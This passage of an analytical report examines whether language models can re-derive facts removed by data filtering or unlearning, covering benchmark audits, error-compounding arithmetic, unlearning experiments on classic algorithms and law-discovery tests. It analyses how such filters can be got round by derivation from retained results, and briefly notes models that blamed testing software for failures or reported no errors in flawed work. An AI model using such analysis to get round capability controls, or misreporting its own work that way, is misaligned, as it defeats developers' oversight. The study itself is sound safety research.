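The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high for the first four benchmarks in the table. For those benchmarks, the auditors checked only questions the model had failed and deleted the flawed ones, so flawed questions it had passed stayed in. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 104 of 202 questions in the run used for the audit. Deleting 86 failed questions raises its score from 51 to 90 percent without any change in its answers.

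The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI. Two reviewers examined each of 196 questions and disagreed on the label for 56, so a third review decided those labels. In 22 of the 56, one reviewer had attributed the failure to a model error. If the third review had done the same in all 22, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures on these four benchmarks, or 14 percent.

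CritPt and CMT-Benchmark provide better evidence, because the auditors reviewed every question in their sets and repaired most of the flawed ones instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83 percent on the 56 audited CritPt questions in their original wording, once the auditors graded it against solutions they had worked out themselves. Anthropic corrected the same benchmark separately, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88 percent on that version. However, a single reviewer handled each CritPt question and could use AI tools, so a reference solution might contain an error that the tested model shares, just as three models missed the same terms in Schwartz's project.

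### The errors that remain

Many of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on the corrected questions do not recur on every attempt. It solved 91 percent of the HLE-Physics questions at least once in four attempts but averaged 79 percent, so about 60 percent of its failed attempts were on questions it sometimes got right. On CMT-Benchmark, that share was 84 percent. Someone who can run the model several times and recognise a right answer would overcome most of these failures.

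Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions that the model failed in at least three of four attempts. In some, the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. For example, one problem required the sum of three symmetry factors of particle diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals. In others, the model overlooked a case that the question allowed. When asked whether a certain system is superconducting, it missed the limit in which electrons cannot move between sites.

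The model also used valid results where they do not apply. In all four attempts at a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it reasoned from the fragments' centre of mass, using their landing positions. But the fragments can land at different times, so these positions do not describe them at any single moment. In three attempts at another problem, the model took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a slightly different quantity. Claude's wrong factorisation formula was also a correct result applied to a situation it does not fit. These are hidden errors, like treating a swinging rod as a point mass.

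The audit did not cover PhysElite or PRL-Bench, but their published examples suggest that some of their questions have similar flaws. In one PhysElite problem, the solver must build a spectrometer from a CD-ROM and measure the light of a bulb. The reference answer, a filament temperature of about 2,940 kelvin, depends on measurements that the problem text does not supply. The sample task that Muhua Zhang and colleagues print in full gives the energy of a system as a sum of three parts without defining them, yet requires numerical answers, some to ten or more decimal places.

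Such flaws would distort the error types as well as the scores. If a question leaves a convention open and the model picks a different one from the reference answer, a judge comparing the two is likely to record a wrong formula. The reported share of conceptual errors on PRL-Bench may therefore be too high. The broad pattern still seems somewhat credible, because Schwartz found serious errors of the same kind in his own field by checking the physics himself.

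### What closed problems leave untested

High corrected scores show that leading models can solve most well-posed physics problems. Whoever writes a well-posed problem has already chosen which effects matter, named the quantity to calculate and made sure that an answer exists. The repairs left the solver even fewer decisions. One CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins without saying whether to use Pauli matrices or spin operators, two common conventions whose energies differ by a factor of four. The auditor added the missing formula. That was the right way to repair a test, but in research the solver has to settle the convention as one of the steps.

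Results on open problems are much weaker. Ansari and colleagues gave several unsolved problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents fully solved none of them and made considerably less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics. One likely reason is that Lean cannot check a physicist's assumptions.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an older benchmark, showed a similar gap. It contains new olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and research problems that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on the olympiad problems and 25 percent on the research problems. A judge model graded each research answer out of ten, giving points for intermediate steps as well as the result, and seven points counted as success. The size of the gap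 is uncertain because much stronger models have appeared since and nobody has audited these marking schemes as the Yale team did.

Re-deriving a filtered fact falls between a closed problem and an open one. People have found the answer before, but the person asking may not be able to say which effects matter, which approximation is safe or which quantity to calculate. These benchmarks also do not remove knowledge from the model, so they do not show how well a model makes those choices in a subject it has never read about.

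### Long campaigns of experiments

Science also involves choosing experiments and carrying their results forward. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) built simulated laboratories where a model investigates a hidden system, such as a circuit with a faulty part. In the longer tasks, called campaigns, the model must submit an answer at the end of each stage and cannot change it afterwards. Later stages use the results of earlier ones, and the campaign succeeds only if every answer is right.

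DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, got the first stage right in 81 to 85 percent of the campaigns it finished. It got the eighth stage right in 38 percent of campaigns with eight or more stages. Of 310 finished five-stage campaigns, 107 were entirely correct. The first error came in stage 1 or 2 in 103 of the other 203 campaigns, and in the last stage in 46.

Lorup concludes that errors mostly start early and propagate, but a constant hazard rate would also produce this pattern. If 107 of 310 campaigns get through five equally risky stages without an error, the chance of failing at each stage is about 19 percent. The first error would then fall in stage 1 or 2 in about 107 campaigns, close to the 103 observed. The last stage stands out because it has 46 first errors, while a constant hazard predicts about 25. It may be harder because its question often draws on several earlier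 answers.

Part of this failure rate came from the model's output limit. Flash reached its limit of 16,384 tokens in 27 percent of its decisions on the harder tasks. With a far larger limit and maximum reasoning effort, it solved 57 of 84 tasks instead of 32. Even then, it solved only 7 of the 14 campaigns with eight or more stages, and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8. A program written to make the best use of the same observations solved 13, so the information needed was nearly always available.

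In one set of harmless chemistry campaigns, the model takes a simulated compound through titration (measuring how much base neutralises an acid), measurements of reaction speed and chromatography (separating a mixture), then plans how much material to load. Each stage depends on numbers that the model measured or submitted earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol completed all 8 campaigns at the shortest length, then 7, 6 and finally 1 of 8 as the campaigns grew longer, while the scripted program completed all of them at every length. Eight attempts per length are too few to give a precise success rate, but the drop at the greatest length is too large to dismiss.

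Lorup read 123 failed episodes from these and other long campaigns, and the cause was usually lost information. The simulation deliberately makes record-keeping harder by showing only the most recent records and providing a small notebook. The model had let measurements disappear from view without writing them down, or had noted a conclusion without its numbers. In Schwartz's project, by contrast, Claude could look up every earlier result in a file. Letting a model keep complete records would therefore remove much of what made the longest campaigns hard, but it would not prevent errors that come from choosing the wrong formula.

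## Finding a derivation without being shown the route

In most experiments on error compounding, the prompt lists the steps for the model to take. Someone who wants to derive a filtered fact has no such list, so they need the model to choose the steps as well as carry them out.

A derivation can fail to reach its result without containing an error. A student working out the pendulum's period might split the forces on the bob into horizontal and vertical parts. Each line could be right, but the unknown tension in the string would appear in both equations, and the student might get stuck. The six-line derivation avoids the tension by considering only the forces along the bob's path. A proof checker would accept the start of either derivation, and a measurement of ε would count every line as correct.

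### The chance of choosing a useful step

Let g now stand for the chance that the model picks a useful next step, given that it has chosen well and made no errors so far. It then has to carry out that step correctly, so it gets through each step with probability (1 − ε)g and through the whole chain with probability

((1 − ε)g)ⁿ.

Suppose a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps (ε) and chooses the right next step 70 percent of the time (g). Its chance of completing a 20-step derivation is about 0.065 percent. If someone supplies the route, g is 1 and the chance is 82 percent. The 50 percent horizon is 69 steps with the route supplied and fewer than two without it. Without the route, halving ε increases the chance of success only to 0.072 percent, while raising g to 90 percent increases it to about 10 percent.

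This version underestimates the chance of success because it treats every step as a choice. After line 3 of the pendulum derivation, the only choice left is to replace sin θ with θ, and the rest is routine. If only c of the n steps require a choice, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿgᶜ. With three choices among the 20 steps, it is 28 percent.

The formula also treats the first bad choice as final, but a person or a model can notice that an approach isn't working and return to an earlier line. How much this helps depends on how soon they recognise a dead end. If the model recognises a useless step immediately, it needs about 29 tries to find 20 useful steps, and its chance of success returns to 82 percent. If it follows each wrong turn for five steps before giving up, it writes about 63 steps in total. If it can tell whether the route was right only from the finished result, it needs about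 1,500 complete attempts on average.

Search therefore works well when there is a signal of progress. A verifier that only checks correctness doesn't provide one, since it also accepts correct lines that lead nowhere. Backtracking also can't help much if the model is very unlikely to generate a necessary step. If 19 choices are easy and the chance of making the twentieth correctly is one in a million, the search will almost certainly fail, even though the derivation is short.

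### Twenty algorithms with recall suppressed

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems with and without the steps, to compare finding a route with following one. They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths and Euclid's for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Every available model was trained on text about these algorithms, and training new models without it would have cost too much. The team therefore used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses chosen knowledge in a finished model.

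For each algorithm, the researchers trained a separate copy of each of three open models to unlearn it. Another language model judged the copies' replies to questions about the algorithm, and the training rewarded replies that were readable but revealed nothing about how the algorithm works. Afterwards, the models revealed nothing in 90 to 96 percent of their replies to test questions, depending on the model.

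Each unlearned model then had to write a program to solve a problem that requires the missing algorithm. The model could run Python code, and a submission counted only if it passed a set of tests within a time limit. After a failed submission, the same model acted as a verifier and wrote a diagnosis to guide the next try. The team ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words.

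Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters.

| Algorithm | Original model, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (run of numbers with the largest sum) | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
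| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 100% | 56% | 70% | 86% |
| Moore (majority item in a list) | 96% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Hierholzer (path using every link once) | 42% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Average of all 20 | 81% | 30% | 39% | 73% |

Gemma-4-12B, the other reasoning model, had similar averages of 35, 41 and 73 percent after unlearning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, rose from 7 to 47 percent.

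Moore's algorithm is short but hard to find, and the number of steps doesn't reveal that difficulty. The algorithm identifies an item that makes up more than half of a list, storing only one candidate and one count. It goes through the list, adding 1 to the count when an item matches the candidate and subtracting 1 when it doesn't. Whenever the count is zero, the next item becomes the candidate. The program takes a few lines, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it correctly every time when given the steps. Without them, the model failed in all 128 trials, and a general hint did not help.

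Difficulty ratings from a programming site predicted the other results better. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with the lowest ratings, all except Moore's. No model recovered any of the six with the highest ratings.

### What the hints separate

If the step-by-step hints supplied only the route, the hinted score would measure execution, and dividing 30 percent by 73 percent would suggest that Qwen3-4B-Thinking found a workable route about 42 percent of the time. Few of the individual algorithms are close to that average. On the ten that the model recovered at least once without hints, the hints raised its average score from 60 to 91 percent. On the other ten, they raised it from zero to 54 percent, nearly two thirds of the total gain. A single value of g is therefore misleading for these tasks, just as a single value of ε is for a chain with two hard steps.

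The general hints had only a small effect, which suggests that most of the difficulty remains even when a model knows the broad approach. Telling a filtered model only which area of science to look in might not help it much.

Execution also failed in some cases. With every step explained, the unlearned model solved Hierholzer's problem 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the original model. A detailed hint also lowered the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, from 45 percent without a hint to 2 percent with step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the hint makes a model follow the description instead of recalling a program it knows, and that the model then misreads the description or writes code that is too slow. The hinted score is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a model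 can execute a route.

Feedback on failed programs raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate but not the number of algorithms it recovered, which stayed at ten of 20. Its average success rate was 20.5 percent with no verifier, 30.1 percent when it diagnosed its own failures and 36.6 percent when a much stronger model diagnosed them. Without feedback, its replies became shorter after each failure, and it sometimes gave up or attributed its failures to the testing software.

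With feedback and 128 trials, the model found each of those ten algorithms on the first submission of at least one trial. Later submissions added no new algorithms. The model found new ideas by starting again, and its revisions mostly repaired programs that already had the right idea. This fits the distinction between choosing a step and carrying it out, though a larger model might get more new ideas from feedback.

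### How much the models had forgotten

The models may have remembered some of the algorithms they recovered rather than reinvented them. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress, and after unlearning, 28 percent of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's replies to the test questions still revealed something about it. The 56 percent recovery rate could partly reflect that remaining knowledge. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as approximate upper limits on what these models could invent.

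But the unlearning may also have suppressed the ability to derive the algorithm. In the team's example, Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward whenever a reply correctly stated the core mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. A model trained this way could learn to avoid deriving the mechanism as well as recalling it. The team left the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk. The models' success with hints shows that they could still write most of the programs, but not that they were still as able to think of the mechanism themselves.

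Unlearning sometimes damaged unrelated abilities too. Gemma-4-12B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell from 82 to 46 percent after it unlearned the algorithm for reversing a Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression. Its failure to recover that algorithm is weak evidence about route-finding, because it had also lost much of its general reasoning ability. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only about four points on average. The team ran the unlearning once for each model and algorithm, so it is unclear how much these results would vary between runs.

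Zero successes in 128 trials also does not rule out rare successes. A model that recovered an algorithm once in 200 attempts on average would score zero in about half of such experiments. A user who can test programs automatically could run thousands of attempts.

In one respect the test was easier than deriving a filtered fact. One prompt, for example, asked for a shortest-path algorithm that takes a number of operations proportional to N², where N is the number of points in the network. This reveals that such an algorithm exists and roughly how fast it is. Someone looking for an unknown result may not know that it exists, and may not have tests to identify it.

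The largest limitation is the size of the models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters. In the autumn of 2026, leading models found proofs of VP ≠ VNP and other open conjectures without being shown a route, since none was known. Those proofs are much better evidence of what leading models can find than results from these smaller models.

### Suppressing only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a milder intervention that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They blocked the tokens that begin an algorithm's name, its misspellings and the names of related algorithms. Average recovery without hints fell by 23 percentage points across four reasoning models. The Stoer–Wagner problem asks how to split a network in two by removing connections with the least total weight. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved it in 70 percent of trials before the names were blocked and in none afterwards. In one trial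 it only looked for the point whose connections had the least total weight. Cutting off that point does split the network, but a different split often removes less weight.

This suggests that writing the name helps a model retrieve the method. Part of the loss may come from a more general disruption, since the blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm included single letters such as "d" and "f", which programmers often use as variable names. Blocking the tokens lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points on a general programming test and 6 points on mathematics problems, much less than the loss in recovery.

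The two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, still solved each problem in at least a fifth of attempts. This means a larger model can often reach the same method without the usual cue. It isn't re-derivation, because the models had not lost any knowledge.

### Unlearning as a test of re-derivation

This use of unlearning comes from Robert Yang's earlier proposal, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025). An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what depends on it. Yang wanted to know whether models generate scientific results or only recombine what they have read. He proposes removing a result from a model, giving the model permitted axioms and tools, and seeing whether it can derive the result in a form that a proof checker or a hidden set of tests can verify.

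If only the result were removed, a model could recover it from closely related material. Yang therefore defines a "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases of the result, the lemmas that lead to it and chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct it. For the pendulum, this might cover the formula for the period, the equation of a harmonic oscillator and the table of its solutions.

It is hard to decide where the closure should end. Newton's laws lead to the pendulum formula, so removing everything the formula follows from would leave nothing to derive it with. Yang avoids this by exempting the permitted axioms, but the choice of axioms then determines how long the derivation has to be. A report that a model did or didn't re-derive a result therefore means little without a list of what remained.

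Yang also proposed checks that the knowledge is really gone, such as rephrasing questions about it, looking for traces inside the network and testing whether a little fine-tuning brings it back. He ran no experiments but suggested pilots, including one on the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues later tested. None of their models recovered the algorithm without hints, but with step-by-step hints they succeeded in 31 to 86 percent of trials.

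The later experiment removed much less than Yang had in mind, because it targeted the named algorithm and left most related methods in place. A model that had lost Dijkstra's algorithm could still know Prim's, which connects all the points in a network with the least total length by repeatedly adding the nearest unconnected point. Dijkstra's algorithm has nearly the same structure but measures distance from the starting point. A model that starts from Prim's algorithm therefore needs a much shorter derivation than Dijkstra did.

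### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on old documents doesn't need unlearning, because it never reads about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such tests and mentions a recent attempt, Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis*. Hla gave GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, puzzles that had led to quantum theory and relativity.

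GPT-1900 is weak even as a model of old prose. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text (lower is better). On text from before its own cutoff, GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion parameters, needed 1.46 bits. TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, needed 1.24, and the modern Llama-3.1-8B needed 0.86. The cutoffs differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, if a model this weak can't explain an experiment that puzzled physicists in 1900, the most likely reason is that it reasons badly in general.

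*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team sees talkie as a step towards testing whether models can reach inventions made after their cutoff, such as the 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but has not reported such a test.

Models trained on pre-1931 text were tested on writing Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few example programs. Given 100 attempts at each problem, they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All of their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing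 a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the derivation took only one step.

Part of the weakness comes from machine transcription of scanned books. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 percent.

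*Chronologic* (2026), a later test of how well models represent the past, suggests that talkie also has trouble using what it has learned. When scored only on the probabilities it gave to possible answers, talkie did better than every other model. But when models had to write their own answers, its conversational version scored 23 on knowledge questions, compared with 98 for the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash. A long derivation requires a model to write down what it knows and build on it, so talkie's failure to find one would be weak evidence that its training text contained too little to find it.

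Successes would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into the training text through new introductions to old books and wrong dates in catalogues. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove such material, but talkie still contains information about Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Yet when asked whether a second world war was likely, it answered no, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A model's answers can thus show no sign of a later fact even though its parameters contain traces of it. Modern influence also entered after pretraining, when the team used Claude models to judge talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it.

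The wording of a question can also give away part of the route. Suppose someone tells a model with a 1900 cutoff that light knocks electrons out of metal, and that the electrons' energy depends on the light's colour but not its brightness. Inferring that light carries energy in packets would be impressive, but the questioner has already picked the relevant results from the thousands available at the time, and the details that matter. Asking whether light might come in packets would give away nearly everything. A fair test would supply a broad collection of observations and leave the model to find the puzzle, which is far beyond what models like GPT-1900 and talkie can do.

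### Inventing laws that nobody has published

Renaming the quantities in a real discovery doesn't reliably prevent recall. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the known facts. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent without them, where guessing gives 50. The exception was the pair of Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, which the model got right in all 12 trials without names because the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable in any notation.

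A law that nobody has published is a cleaner test because the model can't have read the answer. Dong Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described imaginary worlds to three leading models in everyday language. In the simplest, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (F = mv). The models read 12 observations, such as a block moving at full speed the instant someone starts pulling it. They had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate those rules precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and review their own work. Each stage began in a fresh session that contained only the model's earlier answers.

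A second world followed Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. That theory appears many times in the models' training data, usually as an example of a mistake. In the third world, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value per second.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at every world. They passed 6 of 15 attempts in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world and none in Decay World. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 had the right rules and predictions in all five attempts but failed three because its list of rules was redundant or poorly organised. Judged on the physics alone, the models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts there. In most of the remaining failures, Gemini fell back on F = ma.

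In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to the relations of ordinary physics. Familiar physics could therefore hinder a model whose missing fact contradicts what it has learned. A filtered fact differs because it agrees with the science the model keeps. In every world, when the models reviewed their own attempts that contained an error, they reported none at least two thirds of the time.

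These tests also ask for induction, which goes from observations to a law, whereas a model re-deriving a filtered fact would usually go from known laws to a consequence. One could adapt them by stating the altered law and asking for something that follows from it. If F = mv, for example, the equation for a pendulum's small swings becomes θ′ = −(g/L)θ, where g is now the steady speed at which things fall. The solution is a decaying exponential, so the bob creeps back to the bottom and never swings past it. A model that recalled the usual formula for the period would be wrong. (A pendulum in thick syrup behaves similarly, so even this example isn't entirely free of familiar physics.)

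In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered real laws instead of inventing whole worlds. For each of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, they added new terms to a published formula and built a simulator that follows the altered law. A model starts without data, chooses which measurements to request and has up to 30 turns to find the formula. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

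To see how much memory could help, the team first asked the models for each published formula without showing them any data. All 14 models reproduced the formula for 11 problems, and none did for 46.

| Problems | Models recover the published part of the law | Models recover the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that every model recalls | 92% | 12–13% |
| Formula that no model recalls | 61% | 12–13% |

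Recalling the original formula helped models find the familiar part of an altered law but made no difference to whether they found the complete law. On a problem about how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the textbook formula and none found the added structure. Recall therefore doesn't explain the successes on complete laws. The best model, GPT-6, recovered 42 percent of all the altered laws and 39 percent of those based on formulas that no model recalled. Some leading models can thus find a relation they have not read, at least when they know which variables matter and can request data.

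The models also had trouble choosing among their own ideas. In related tasks with fixed data, Yiming Huang and colleagues scored every formula that a model tried. Weaker models often tried formulas about as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. GPT-5.4-mini also had to choose among complete solutions from its separate runs. Going from 5 solutions to 20 raised the best available score by about 5 points, but the score of the solution it chose rose by less than 2.

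## How long a derivation must be to put a fact out of reach

A filtered fact can be out of reach for three reasons. It may not follow from anything the model knows. It may follow, but only by a chain too long for the time, computation or number of attempts available. Or the model may produce it among so many wrong answers that nobody can tell which one is right. The number of steps determines only whether the second reason applies, and that number means little unless the budget, starting point and date are also specified.

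### Missing, too long or unrecognisable

A measured constant is the simplest example of a fact that doesn't follow from general laws alone. Newton's laws give the period of a pendulum as 2π√(L/g), but they don't determine whether g is 9.81 metres per second squared, as on Earth, or 1.62, as on the Moon. A model that has lost the Earth value can still calculate it if it has retained the gravitational constant G and the Earth's mass M and radius R, because GM/R² gives 9.82.

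The 700th decimal of π follows from the definition of a circle, but for a long time nobody could calculate that far reliably. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimals he had calculated by hand. A mistake made every decimal from the 528th onwards wrong, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. A laptop can now calculate them in a fraction of a second, so whether a derivation is too long depends on the tools as well as the number of steps.

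The period of the swinging rod is an answer that nobody can recognise as correct by sight. A model might give it as 2π√(L/g) in some attempts and 2π√(2L/3g) in others, and both look plausible. Timing a real rod with a stopwatch would show in a minute which is right. A reader who can't do that and doesn't know the theory still doesn't know the period, even though the right formula is on the screen.

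Better reasoning can make a long derivation feasible, but it can't supply a missing measurement. It helps the model or the user recognize a correct answer only if one of them has something to check the answer against.

### Facts that only data can supply

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues study how far a model's training data limit the new facts it can produce. They build on an earlier theory that distinguishes two kinds of fact. A model can learn arbitrary facts, such as a novel's publication date, only from observation, while systematic facts, such as 2.345754 < 8.754, follow from rules. They think scientific discoveries fit neither group well, because scientists often guess at something that the evidence favours but doesn't settle.

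In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two open models on materials from a public database as of November 2024, then asked them to name materials added by September 2025. The prompt gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that left out the composition. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The larger this share, the more new materials the models named correctly. Their statistical explanation is that a sample with many one-off examples suggests that much of the field is missing from it, so a well-calibrated model gives more probability to things it has never seen.

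Letting the model reason for longer raised the number of correct answers but left this trend in place. Data from another science did not make up for missing data either. Models trained on gene regulation alone did much worse at naming materials, although the same data helped slightly when combined with materials data. (Some of the gap may only reflect practice with the form of the questions.)

These results concern facts that someone has to guess from incomplete evidence. They have little bearing on long deductions because, in the theory, any fact the training data determine counts as known, even if deriving it would take a million steps. A filter should therefore protect best when the missing fact is a measurement, or when only data from the removed field could narrow the possibilities.

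### Distance from the nearest retained result

When a fact does follow, the model can start from the nearest result it has retained rather than from first principles. The red line in hydrogen's spectrum, for example, has a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Suppose that deriving this from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, takes 60 lines. Most of them go into finding the atom's energy levels, which are −13.6/n² electronvolts for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last three lines give the energies for n = 3 and n = 2, the difference of 1.89 electronvolts between them, and the corresponding wavelength.

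With an error rate of 5 percent per line, a model that must work through all 60 lines of the derivation succeeds 4.6 percent of the time. If it has retained the formula for the energy levels, it has only three lines left and succeeds 86 percent of the time. A filter that removed every mention of 656 nanometres but left the formula would therefore do almost nothing to stop the model from deriving that wavelength.

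Removing the formula as well might not be enough. Spectroscopists had an empirical rule for the hydrogen wavelengths decades before anyone could derive the energy levels, and a model that remembers the rule needs only a one-line derivation. The relevant length is that of the shortest derivation from anything the model has retained. Knowing one derivation gives a developer only an upper limit on this length, and failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

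Filters tend to leave material close to the removed subject, because developers want the model to remain useful in neighbouring science. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to tell unwanted documents from general biology. In one version of their later training data, they replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. But documents that share vocabulary with a removed subject are also a likely place to find intermediate results, which a keyword count or a test of final facts wouldn't reveal.

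### Thresholds with and without repair

The way errors are repaired affects the threshold even more than the starting point does. Suppose a user can run 1,000 independent attempts and would recognise the right answer, and the model knows the route but gets 2 percent of steps wrong. A fact counts here as out of reach if the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is below 1 percent, which means each attempt succeeds less than about once in 100,000 times.

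If the model never repairs an error, the horizon formula gives a threshold of 570 steps. The threshold rises slowly with the number of attempts, from 228 steps for one attempt to 912 for a million. Halving the error rate raises it from 570 steps to about 1,150, a larger increase than multiplying the attempts by a thousand would give.

The table compares this case with others. The rows with self-correction use the two-state model, in which a wrong chain has a 20 percent chance of repair at each step. In the rows with checking, retries are unlimited.

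| What happens to errors | Chance that one 570-step attempt is right | Length that puts the fact out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model never repairs them | 0.001% | 570 steps |
| The model can repair all of them | 91% | None |
| The model can repair nine in ten | 29% | About 5,700 steps |
| A verifier checks every step, and 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong | 57% | About 11,500 steps |
| A perfect verifier checks every step | 100% | None |

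"None" means that errors alone would not stop the derivation at any length, though writing the steps still takes compute. Making 1,000 attempts at a 570-step chain means writing up to 570,000 steps. With a perfect verifier and retries of single steps, the same amount of writing would complete a chain of about 559,000 steps.

All these thresholds assume that the model takes the right route. Five choices that a model gets right one time in ten reduce the chance of a correct derivation to one in 100,000, as much as 570 steps of routine work do. A derivation of only five steps can therefore put a fact out of reach if the model gets no feedback on which choices were good.

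Attempts are also less independent than the calculation assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If a model always gets a derivation wrong, the derivation can be out of reach even if it is much shorter than 570 steps, because a thousand attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one.

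### Recognising the right answer

The thresholds also assume that the user would recognize the right answer. In the example of a 20-step derivation without a route, about one attempt in 1,500 was right. If the wrong answers look just as plausible, 1,500 attempts give the user on average one right answer and 1,499 wrong ones, and 15,000 attempts give ten right and 14,990 wrong. Picking one at random succeeds about one time in 1,500 in both cases.

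More attempts do help if the wrong answers are all different. A vote among 15,000 attempts would then find the right answer even if only 10 reached it. But wrong answers to a derivation often agree, because they come from the same tempting mistake. If just 1 percent of attempts treated a rod as a point mass, the resulting formula would appear 150 times and win the vote.

A strict enough test can separate the candidates. Suppose one of 1,500 candidates is right, and a test passes every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. About 16 candidates pass, and each has only a 6 percent chance of being right. A second, independent test of the same quality raises this to 87 percent. Independent tests are hard to find, since a formula from a plausible but wrong model is likely to pass checks of its units and of a simple limiting case for the same reason.

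A test's speed matters as much as its strictness. A proof checker that takes one second per candidate can test 1,500 candidates in 25 minutes, but an experiment that takes a day per candidate would need about four years to test the same number.

Uzunoglu and colleagues proved that a model that produces new true statements also produces new false ones, in a ratio that depends on how strongly the data favour each candidate. If the data make every candidate between 10 and 50 percent likely, the model produces between one and nine false statements for each true one on average. Their experiments fit this result. When GPT-OSS-20B had to name unseen materials from the same 2024 database, its correct and incorrect new answers both increased as the share of training examples that appeared only once rose.

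One of their two measures counted a success if any of 16 answers matched the later database. That is a fair way to find out what a model can produce. A chemist without the later database would have 16 candidates and no label on the right one, so success rates of this kind overstate what an unaided user would learn. (They may also understate it a little, because the scoring gave no credit for a different material that would have met the requirements.)

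A model could also do the judging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests, which added some tasks without a simple automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are just above METR's bar for designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Judging philosophy is very different from deriving the period of a rod, so this is indirect evidence about physics. It suggests that models' ability to recognize good work without an external check lags behind their ability to produce it, and that the gap is narrowing.

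### How fast a margin disappears

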